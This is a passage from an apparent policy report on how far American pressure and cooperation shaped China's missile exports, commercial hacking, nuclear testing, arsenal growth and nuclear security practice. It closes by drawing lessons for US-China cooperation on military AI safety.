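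Medeiros distinguishes "major" American influence, without which China probably would not have changed, from "supportive" influence, which sped up or widened a change already under way. On nuclear issues, American influence was mostly supportive. China joined the NPT in 1992 partly because its own officials had come to see the treaty as legitimate and useful to Chinese security. On missiles, by contrast, few people in China wanted any limits. Chinese strategists regarded missiles as ordinary conventional weapons and the MTCR as discriminatory, and the companies selling missiles needed the money.

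American pressure made the most difference on missiles, where China kept its promises least well. The changes that lasted were mostly ones that Chinese officials already partly wanted. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to steer the PLA. Medeiros concludes that acceptance of the underlying norm matters more than rewards and penalties, and that promises extracted by heavy pressure are hard to sustain. However, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, credits American diplomacy with a "significant and enduring role".

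The missile promises were a modest achievement. China went from selling complete missiles to several countries to supplying parts and know-how mainly to Pakistan and Iran. It wrote export rules, and some companies set up offices to apply them. But Kan warns that technical help also let customers make their own missiles, including longer-range ones, and pass technology on to others. Over twenty years, a production line in Pakistan may have done more harm than another shipment of M-11 missiles would have.

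### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly support others who did. The pledge barred a Chinese agency from stealing a turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer, but it did not cover ordinary espionage, such as breaking into the Pentagon's networks.

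Washington had been building pressure on Beijing for more than two years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed years of corporate theft to PLA Unit 61398. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. An executive order in April 2015 allowed the president to freeze hackers' property. By September newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies were close, and a week before Xi's visit Obama told business leaders that the measures would show Beijing this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

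The best-known attempt to measure whether the promise changed what Chinese hackers did is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It used evidence from its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service for clients and its security products. It found that between early 2013 and mid-2016 these groups broke into victims' networks in 262 cases, 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

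Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the monthly number of active break-ins had fallen by 90 per cent over two years, and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further dip before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Some hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye caught 13 groups inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

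Xi's own reforms are a rival explanation for the decline. From 2013 his anti-corruption campaign punished officials and officers who used state resources for private ends, and that may well have included soldiers hacking for profit. In February 2014 Xi took personal charge of a new body for internet security. The PLA's main reorganisation, which put its hackers under the Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015. That was too late to have started the decline, although officers who expected the reorganisation may have changed their habits early.

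The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 fits the timing just as well, since the numbers began to fall immediately afterwards. FireEye lists Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure as causes but does not rank them.

A breakdown by country might have distinguished between these explanations. If Xi was imposing discipline, break-ins should have fallen everywhere, whereas fear of American punishment should have produced a sharper drop in the United States. FireEye gives one total for the United States and one for the 25 other countries combined, but no monthly series for either. The blog emptywheel also complained that FireEye gave no detail on where the decline had occurred. It added that companies may discover a break-in months or years later, so the most recent figures could still rise. Late discoveries would make the end of the decline look steeper than it was, but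 they are less likely to explain a fall that had lasted two years.

Individual hacking groups behaved differently. One stopped attacking organisations in the United States but kept breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, which looks like a response to American pressure. Another used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, with no apparent change in behaviour.

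FireEye's count is also broader than the pledge because it includes every successful break-in, whatever the hackers wanted. The company admits that stolen navigation technology could be equally useful in a missile or a commercial product. The total could have fallen because China cut back on spying that the pledge allowed.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that it said had run from about 2006 to 2018 in association with China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. American officials called it a breach of the 2015 commitment. The officers indicted in 2014 had belonged to the PLA, so some of the theft may have moved to a different agency rather than stopped. On this evidence, the pledge got Beijing to accept a public rule it had never accepted before and may have prolonged a lull in hacking that had already begun,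 but Washington was alleging violations within about three years.

### Why sales and theft are easier to bargain over than weapons

Companies that sell missiles abroad mainly want money, and Washington can offer them another way to earn it, which was the reasoning behind the satellite launches. The PLA buys targeting systems because it expects to need them in a war, possibly against the United States, and a licence to launch satellites would do little to compensate for losing that war. Even among the export cases, the hardest sales to stop were those that served China's strategy as well as earning money, above all the sales to Pakistan.

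Neither bargain required China to weaken its own forces. It could stop exporting the M-11 while keeping as many as it liked, and it could stop stealing turbine designs while continuing to spy on the American military. China's own nuclear arsenal was much harder to negotiate over. Rules on how the PLA tests its software, or on when an officer must approve a strike, would also apply to the armed forces themselves.

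Compliance was also easier to observe, because exports and thefts cross borders. During a dispute over Chinese anti-ship missiles for Iran in the late 1980s, an American official showed China's foreign minister satellite photographs of the weapons being loaded onto a ship in a Chinese port and of the same ship unloading in an Iranian one. Hacking leaves much of its evidence on the victim's computers. The victim can hire a company like FireEye to look for it, but no foreign company has comparable access to a PLA test range.

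Even good evidence did not settle matters. The minister who was shown the photographs denied the sale. The United States took eight years to rule formally that Pakistan had received complete M-11s. In 2000 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, attributed such delays to the high standard of proof in American law and the serious consequences of imposing sanctions. American officials also struggled to tell whether the Chinese government had approved a given sale or a company had acted alone, and Tenet told senators in 2002 that both happened.

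The closest military AI equivalent of the missile bargain would therefore be a limit on China's exports of autonomous weapons, rather than on the PLA's use of them. Exported weapons would leave China by ship or aircraft, foreign buyers would handle them, and outsiders could examine wreckage on battlefields. A Chinese manufacturer might give up these sales in exchange for other business. Beijing would probably also want to discuss American drones for Taiwan. In 2002 a Chinese foreign ministry official answered complaints about missile exports by calling American arms sales to the island "also a kind of proliferation".

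## China's own nuclear arsenal: a test ban accepted, limits refused

Unlike China's promises on missile exports and hacking, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which it signed in September 1996, applied to its own forces. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that this was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons. Since 2020 Washington has also pressed China to limit the size of its arsenal, but Beijing has refused and kept building more weapons.

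### What China gave up

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including very small ones. A country that stops testing can keep its warheads and build more of any design it has already proved, but it can't be sure that a substantially new design will work. The ban therefore limits the quality of an arsenal more than its size. It also favoured the countries that had tested most. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, and American laboratories had the money and equipment to check ageing warheads without exploding them.

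Gill and Medeiros describe a bitter argument in Beijing. The weapons laboratories and much of the PLA said that China was "not technically ready" for a test ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. They feared that better American warheads and future missile defences would leave China unable to strike back. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would bring calmer conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leadership sided with the ministry.

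By then China was almost alone in still testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had held their last tests by September 1992, and France held its last in January 1996. Japan froze its grant aid to China in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, complained formally about environmental damage. China set off its final explosion in late July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day, hours before the treaty talks resumed in Geneva (Poole, 1996, *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*). The UN General Assembly approved the treaty text in September by 158 votes to 3, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and China was the second country to sign, after the United States.

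### Concern for standing, or a finished test series?

In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston considers three processes that might lead a government to cooperate when doing so does not serve its material power. Officials may copy how others behave in an unfamiliar institution, they may change their minds, or they may give way to social influence, seeking praise and avoiding disapproval without changing their minds. China's acceptance of the test ban is mainly a case of social influence. *Status as a Reward* describes the mechanism as "back-patting", in which praise strengthens a state's sense of its own worth whether or not it brings material benefit.

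Much of Johnston's evidence comes from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, as Olson (2012) notes in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book. Johnston concentrates on diplomats, who are the people most likely to feel disapproval in a Geneva conference room. Weapons scientists might have given a different account. But Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer in the Chinese delegation, gives a similar one in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which lists a wish "to meet the trend of the modern world" among the reasons for signing.

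*Coercive Engagement* offers a rival explanation, "rhetorical entrapment". China had called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons for decades, so the United States and its allies could hold it to its own words. On this view, Chinese leaders needed only to see that a refusal would make their past speeches look empty, whether or not they cared about praise.

Both explanations give little weight to material pressure, although there was some. Japan froze its grants, for example, but never cut its much larger loans. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion column, mentions a press report that US Defense Secretary William Perry offered China technology for simulating tests on computers if it signed. That is thin evidence, and neither inducement looks large enough to have persuaded China to give up nuclear testing.

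A more serious objection is that China stopped testing only because it had finished its programme of tests. It held six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its average rate. Meanwhile its negotiators delayed the talks by demanding an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and objecting to inspection procedures. In early June 1996 Beijing announced that it would hold just one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections.

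China already had good warhead designs by then. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang uses new Chinese sources to argue that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders believed. China's government said in 1999 that it had mastered miniaturisation in the 1970s and 1980s, but it had a motive to exaggerate because it was answering a US congressional committee that accused it of stealing American warhead designs.

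Of the two explanations, the order of events makes it seem more likely that China's leaders accepted a deadline for the sake of the country's standing, and that its scientists then raced to meet it. China promised publicly in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by the end of 1996, and Gill and Medeiros infer that its leaders had already decided in principle. The burst of testing came afterwards, some of it in July and August, outside the usual months. Scientists who had already finished their work would have had little reason to hurry. The success of the tests made the treaty much easier to sign, and if the last ones had failed, Beijing might well have found more objections to the text.

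A former Chinese negotiator wrote in China Daily (2014) that the United States "exerted great pressure" on China, a kind of first-hand account missing from most such cases. But China's own announcement in 1996 credited the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons. Washington had helped to create a situation in which China was the last country still testing, and many governments that Beijing wanted to lead then disapproved. Without their disapproval, American pressure would probably have achieved less.

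### An unratified treaty and a disputed explosion

Neither the United States nor China has ratified the test ban treaty, although in January 2011 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao declared their support for its early entry into force. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Sha Zukang, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said Beijing was gravely disappointed. SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* suggests that China may be waiting for the Americans to ratify first.

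The delay matters because China's negotiators insisted that the treaty take effect only once every state capable of testing had joined, and several still have not. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, points out that no one can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, although the treaty's monitoring stations already operate.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of a "yield-producing" nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 (Pant, 2026, *China's 'Secret' Nuclear Test*). They said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that much less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock and distant instruments record a far weaker signal. China's ambassador in Geneva rejected the accusation as a false narrative. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty's organisation, said its network had detected nothing consistent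 with a nuclear test explosion on that date. Floyd had praised China's role in the test-ban regime a few months earlier, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025).

Floyd's statement does not clear China, since decoupling is meant to evade such a network. American experts are still working on how to detect small nuclear blasts, and on 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment directly to the accusation against China. The US government also has an interest in whether China tested, because President Trump had already called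 in October 2025 for American testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries.

The accusation is therefore unproven, and Rombach and Wirth also treat it as an open question in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*. If it is true, China's restraint lasted at most 24 years instead of 30. Even then, the treaty would have kept China from returning to the large explosions of earlier decades, which would be hard to hide anywhere.

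### Why Beijing refused limits on numbers

China has long said that the countries with the biggest arsenals must cut first. As Gill and Medeiros record, in the early 1980s China offered to discuss strategic weapons once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved theirs. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" reductions instead. The United States has since cut its stockpile by more than 80 per cent from its late-1980s level, which would easily satisfy the original condition, but China has not joined any talks on reductions.

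The first Trump administration tried to bring China into three-way talks with Russia. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty seats. The following month Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said that China would happily take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. This was a refusal, since the United States held more than ten times as many warheads.

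The two governments held arms control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. China had linked arms control to its own grievance, as it did with missile exports in the 1990s. Yet Xi agreed to the nuclear pledge with Biden four months later, so China was evidently willing to state a principle while refusing to discuss numbers.

China had good reasons to find a ceiling on warheads harder to accept than a test ban. The ban applied the same rule to everyone, while a ceiling would either fix China's inferiority in a treaty or require Washington to accept equality. A ceiling also requires counting warheads, and China has relied on secrecy to protect a small force. When Sha Zukang represented China at the disarmament talks in Geneva, he said that absolute military transparency was impossible. China also faced less international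 pressure to accept a ceiling than it had faced over testing in 1996. Most governments had wanted China to stop testing, but the demand for three-way limits came mainly from the United States, and even Russia would not press China to join.

Contact resumed in 2026, but the two sides have not agreed on any limits. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported quiet talks about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Atwood and Winkie report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the administration wants each side to let the other inspect some of its nuclear facilities.

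The United States and China argue over even simple notifications. China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific on 6 July. A State Department official complained that some affected countries had received no warning and the others "only two hours' notice at best", while a Chinese diplomat called the notice proof of goodwill (ChinaTechNews, *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*).

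### From 290 warheads to more than 600

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 now, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published the figure of 620 in June (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). A month later, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave about the same number. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Kristensen and Korda also help prepare the institute's estimates.

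The Pentagon's count is close to theirs. In its latest annual report on the PLA, covered in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025), the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s in 2024 and noted that production had slowed. It still expected China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, roughly twice its average since 2019.

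Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon says China is developing the ability to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. This ability would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

Some Americans expect a larger buildup. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a statement that China may reach parity with the United States within four or five years. To match just the roughly 1,700 warheads that the United States deploys, China would need to add more than 200 a year in that time. Zhang thinks parity is impossible, but also that a shortage of nuclear material limits China less than many analysts assume.

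The test ban has done little to slow any of this. Zhang finds that the new missiles carry warheads based on designs that China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. China accepted a limit on new designs when it could manage without them, and the treaty did not stop it from building more warheads from the old ones.

### American weapons as a cause

M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros set out the best-known account of China's nuclear strategy in a 2010 article in *International Security*. They argue that Chinese leaders wanted "assured retaliation", a force just large enough for some of it to survive an attack and hit back. For decades China hardly had even that. As the United States improved its missile defences and long-range precision weapons, Chinese planners worried that a first strike could destroy most of their missiles and interceptors could stop the rest.

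This matters more to a small force, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can reach its rival, and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. If the rival's defences can stop 10 missiles, the country cannot retaliate. With 300 missiles and the same proportion of losses, 30 survive and 20 get through, so the larger force deters against the same defences. Conventional precision weapons make the problem worse, since an American president might be more willing to use them than nuclear ones.

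Fiona Cunningham and Fravel tested this reasoning in 2015 against Chinese military writings and interviews with Chinese experts. They found real concern about American capabilities, and predicted that China would keep its strategy of retaliation while enlarging its arsenal modestly. This concern predated the build-up, which supports the view that American weapons helped cause it. But the arsenal has since grown far more than they predicted, so either Beijing came to see a much greater threat than they expected, or something else also drove the growth.

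In Zhang's explanation, American weapons are still the main cause of China's build-up. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and stopped enlarging it once it could hit Soviet cities. That force could barely reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. This would explain why outsiders saw the silo fields only in 2021, although the United States had withdrawn from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

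Tong Zhao doubts that survival is the main motive. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he stresses political motives, including a belief among China's leaders that a bigger arsenal will make Washington respect China and accept its rise. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), he calls Chinese nuclear restraint a myth that hides the dangers of the build-up. If Zhao is right, Xi may want a large force for reasons beyond countering interceptors, and experts who disagree may find it hard to tell him so.

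The armed forces have interests too. Xi's reforms made the missile troops a full service, the Rocket Force, which gave them more weight in budget disputes. In *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*, Erickson (2025) links the expansion to the PLA's goals for 2027 and notes that it has continued despite the removal of senior officers for disciplinary offences.

The available evidence does not settle how much each cause contributed. China's official statements don't help much. In its November 2025 white paper, China still says that it keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires, which could describe an arsenal of almost any size. The best test would be for the United States to limit its missile defences and see whether China slowed its buildup. Neither Republicans nor Democrats have been willing to try that since 2002, and Trump's plan for a much larger shield, the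 Golden Dome, would expand those defences.

Those who blame American weapons for China's nuclear buildup do not dispute that it went against American wishes. Washington said it built its interceptors mainly against North Korea and Iran, and it wanted China's arsenal to stay small. China responded by adding missiles and preparing to launch them faster. American pressure therefore did not steer China's programme, because the change it produced was close to the opposite of what the United States wanted.

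The same distinction applies to AI. In Qi Haotian's example of AI that finds a weaker rival's missiles, American progress would make China less cautious even if American diplomats were urging caution. The distinction also suggests a form of leverage that Washington has but does not want to use. Zhang concludes that the size of China's force will depend heavily on which defences and precision weapons the United States builds. An American offer to limit them might therefore interest Beijing more than a warning would, although the offer would achieve less if Zhao is right about the motives. FDD (2026) recommends almost the reverse, a review of what forces the United States now needs in a three-way arms race.

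### Satellites: the conduct without the promise

Anti-satellite weapons are a smaller case with a different result. In January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its old weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up, and broke it into more than 3,000 trackable pieces. Many governments protested because the debris endangered everyone's satellites and would stay in orbit for decades. A year later the United States shot down a failing satellite of its own, but at a much lower altitude, so the debris soon fell out of orbit.

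Cunningham's book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* treats such weapons as part of a wider Chinese choice to find ways to pressure a stronger United States without threatening nuclear war. China developed precise conventional missiles and the means to attack satellites and computer networks. American superiority again shaped a Chinese programme that Washington did not want.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. That December the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, and China voted against it. Chinese diplomats objected that the American promise covered only tests, leaving countries free to develop, keep and use the weapons, and that the United States had already done the testing it needed. China prefers a treaty it drafted with Russia, which would ban weapons in space but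 has no means of verification.

China has nevertheless not destroyed another satellite since 2007, although American officials say it has tested similar missiles without hitting one. It had therefore followed the main American rule for 15 years before Washington proposed it, and it kept following the rule after voting against it. The protests of 2007 may have contributed to this restraint. China has also launched hundreds of satellites since then, and the risk of endangering them with another cloud of debris may have contributed too.

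## Sharing safety technology with a rival: the nuclear laboratory exchanges

In the 1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories showed their Chinese counterparts how to guard and account for nuclear material. Unlike the cases of sanctions and diplomatic pressure, this help did not require China to give anything up. It is also the closest precedent for the exchanges of testing principles that Kahl and others propose for military AI. But China had earlier asked for something more sensitive, a lock for its warheads, and the United States had refused.

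### Why Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. Soldiers can therefore keep the weapon while political leaders keep the code, and a thief or rebellious officer can't arm it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in allied countries in Europe.

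Locks on American nuclear weapons offered no protection against a Soviet officer who fired without orders. His missile would have destroyed an American city, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the Kremlin had not ordered the launch. The Kennedy administration therefore wanted Moscow to know about the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described it in a public speech on arms control. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), sharing was possible because both sides could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

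The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to want control over their officers, so the American speech may have sped up the decision but probably did not cause it.

### The lock that China asked for

Harold Agnew, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the 1970s, toured China's test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. When Agnew passed the request on, Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading looks doubtful. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping countries without them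 to get them, but China already had its own and wanted help with locking them.

China's warheads seem to have needed safety improvements. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also did not appear to contain insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or on impact.

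Hecker took four colleagues to the Chinese weapons institute in Mianyang that October, and their hosts showed particular interest in working together on warhead safety. He recommended that Washington agree. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

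China improved its warheads despite the American refusal, which may have slowed its work on safety but did not prevent it. China held a nuclear test the week Hecker's group was in Mianyang, and in its last test, in July 1996, it claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives. Hecker's team also suspected that Russia had by then helped China with locks.

### Sensors and software in a vault near Beijing

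The official exchange began with a letter from Robert Einhorn of the State Department in July 1994. The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories took part for the United States. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy also took part. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), by Prindle, who managed the work at Sandia, describes the arrangements. Each side paid its own costs, whereas in a parallel programme with Russia the Americans sent money.

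The main project was a joint demonstration at the civilian institute in the summer of 1998. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, real nuclear material, and neutron counters, which can measure the material inside a closed container. The Americans provided intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. Combined, the equipment could show whether someone had entered the room and whether anything was missing. The audience was Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers, who would have to decide whether to install such systems.

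Some of the influence came through persuasion. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how weapons laboratories help their government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. A representative of the Chinese weapons academy concluded, as the Americans had hoped, that his own institute should have a similar role, saying "the government has to listen to us." China issued new export regulations that same week, so the workshop cannot have caused them, but it may have helped prepare people to apply them.

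Secrecy limited even projects that looked harmless. The Americans proposed that both countries record the ground tremors from mining, so that analysts could tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders estimate the size of past Chinese explosions.

The fear was reasonable. Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that what American visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth at Lop Nur later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely. Hecker adds that three of the five Americans who went there in 1990 were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

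### How the Cox Report ended the work

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories that October. An informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China held secret details of American warheads, including the submarine-launched W-88. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. Intense press coverage followed, and the government dismissed and prosecuted a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

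The committee also criticised the exchanges directly, in passages quoted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999). It said that senior Chinese visitors had come to collect intelligence and that meetings gave China a chance to pick out American scientists as targets. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, answered that everyone involved had recognised this risk from the start and had taken steps to manage it, which the committee did not discuss.

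The dates support Di Capua on one point, since the joint workshops began in 1996 and cannot have been the source of secrets that the informant revealed in 1995. The earlier visits, which had gone on since the late 1970s, could still have been a source. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified information by spying, and thought China was more likely to have used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for a proper assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting that they might have value for safety. Hecker, who is defending a programme he helped to create, says that Congress ignored this advice.

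Beijing formally broke off contact with the laboratories. When the Americans tried to resume in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's warhead work, demanded a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Chinese weapons scientists cared about the wording because the Cox Report had hurt them too. Many people in China, including some of the scientists' own relatives, believed its claim that the scientists' achievements were stolen.

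Work with China's civilian nuclear organisations recovered. The two countries held a second demonstration in 2005, secured radioactive sources before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and later built a nuclear security training centre near the capital. Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, also lists work to strengthen Chinese regulations and inspections. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang had called that year for the laboratory exchanges to resume with less sensitive activities, but they did not resume. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, rivalry has since derailed official engagement even on nuclear security, although experts met unofficially at the training centre in July 2026.

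American help changed rules, training and equipment in China's civilian nuclear sector, and some of those changes have lasted for two decades. Its effect on the armed forces is much less certain. Hecker believes better practices spread from the civilian institute to the weapons sites, but he is not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it.

### Why some safety methods need people to carry them

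In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when a leading nuclear power helps other countries secure their weapons. He compares four cases in which the United States could have helped: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. Because the United States is the potential helper in every case, Ding can look for differences in the technology and in the relations between the two countries' specialists.

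Ding's answer is based on how complicated the method is. The United States could pass on the basic idea of a lock in a speech. But a modern lock is part of the warhead's design, and fitting one takes know-how that engineers find hard to write down. Ding argues that specialists can pass on such methods only through sustained contact, in which they learn what they can safely discuss and come to trust each other. American and Russian scientists had that kind of contact. American scientists had a newer relationship with China's weapons scientists, which broke down, and even less contact with Pakistan's. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear sites, but did not share its warhead locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

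The argument fits the Chinese case well, but four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. In the 1990s, Washington was far more afraid that Russia would lose control of its weapons than that China would. Russian scientists also had as much to teach as to learn, since the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, many times more than China. American officials turned down China's request for locks in the 1980s, then kept warhead safety off the agenda in 1994, before contact had much chance to develop. Contact between specialists may be necessary for sharing complex methods, but it depends on governments allowing them to meet.

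Hecker's account also shows a drawback of contact. He thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories worked, including how they trained people and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Engineers who spend months learning how Americans test a safety device can use the same methods to test other technology.

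After contact with the American laboratories ended, China's weapons scientists continued to work with Russian weapons institutes. That cooperation began in 1992 and was still going on in 2020. As far as Hecker can tell from Russian publications, it has dealt mainly with the science behind nuclear weapons rather than with safety and security.

### A safer weapon is easier to use

A country that worries about accidents has a reason to store its warheads away from its missiles, as China long did. Once the warheads have good locks and explosives that resist accidental detonation, it can keep them mounted and ready to fire. Safer warheads may therefore help a country move to the riskier posture of launch on warning. China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety is tied to military capability, since they produced warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer.

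Safety and military capability can be even harder to separate with AI than with nuclear weapons. Suppose a navy tests ship-identification software on 10,000 images and finds that it is wrong 2 per cent of the time overall, but 30 per cent of the time in fog at dusk. The navy could publish its test method with little risk. The method is to sort the images by weather and light, measure the error rate for each group, and set a pass mark for the worst one. But an enemy that saw the results would know to attack in fog at dusk. And if a rival navy used the method to find and fix the same weakness in its own software, its missiles would become less likely to hit a ferry but also more likely to hit a destroyer.

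Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. He is writing about civilian AI, where gains in safety and capability are often separate. For the ship-recognition software, a gain in safety is largely also a gain in capability.

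A method for stopping a weapon comes closer to passing Sheehan's test. A drone that refuses to fire without a valid authorisation, or returns home when it detects a fault in its sensors, is less likely to start a fight by accident but no better at finding targets. The donor still takes some risk by sharing such a method, because a commander who trusts the safeguard may send out more drones.

### What rivals could share about AI

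Bucknall and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to sort AI safety work by how safely rivals could share it. They look for four dangers: joint work could make AI in general more powerful, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware and its weak points |
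| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state writes the rules to suit its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner uses them for other work or plants a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | The tests show a rival how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They worry that evaluation methods can also make models more capable. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and one of their methods, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many ordinary tasks. But the difficulty of sharing varies within each area. A test for false or biased answers reveals little of military value, while a test of hacking ability may reveal a great deal.

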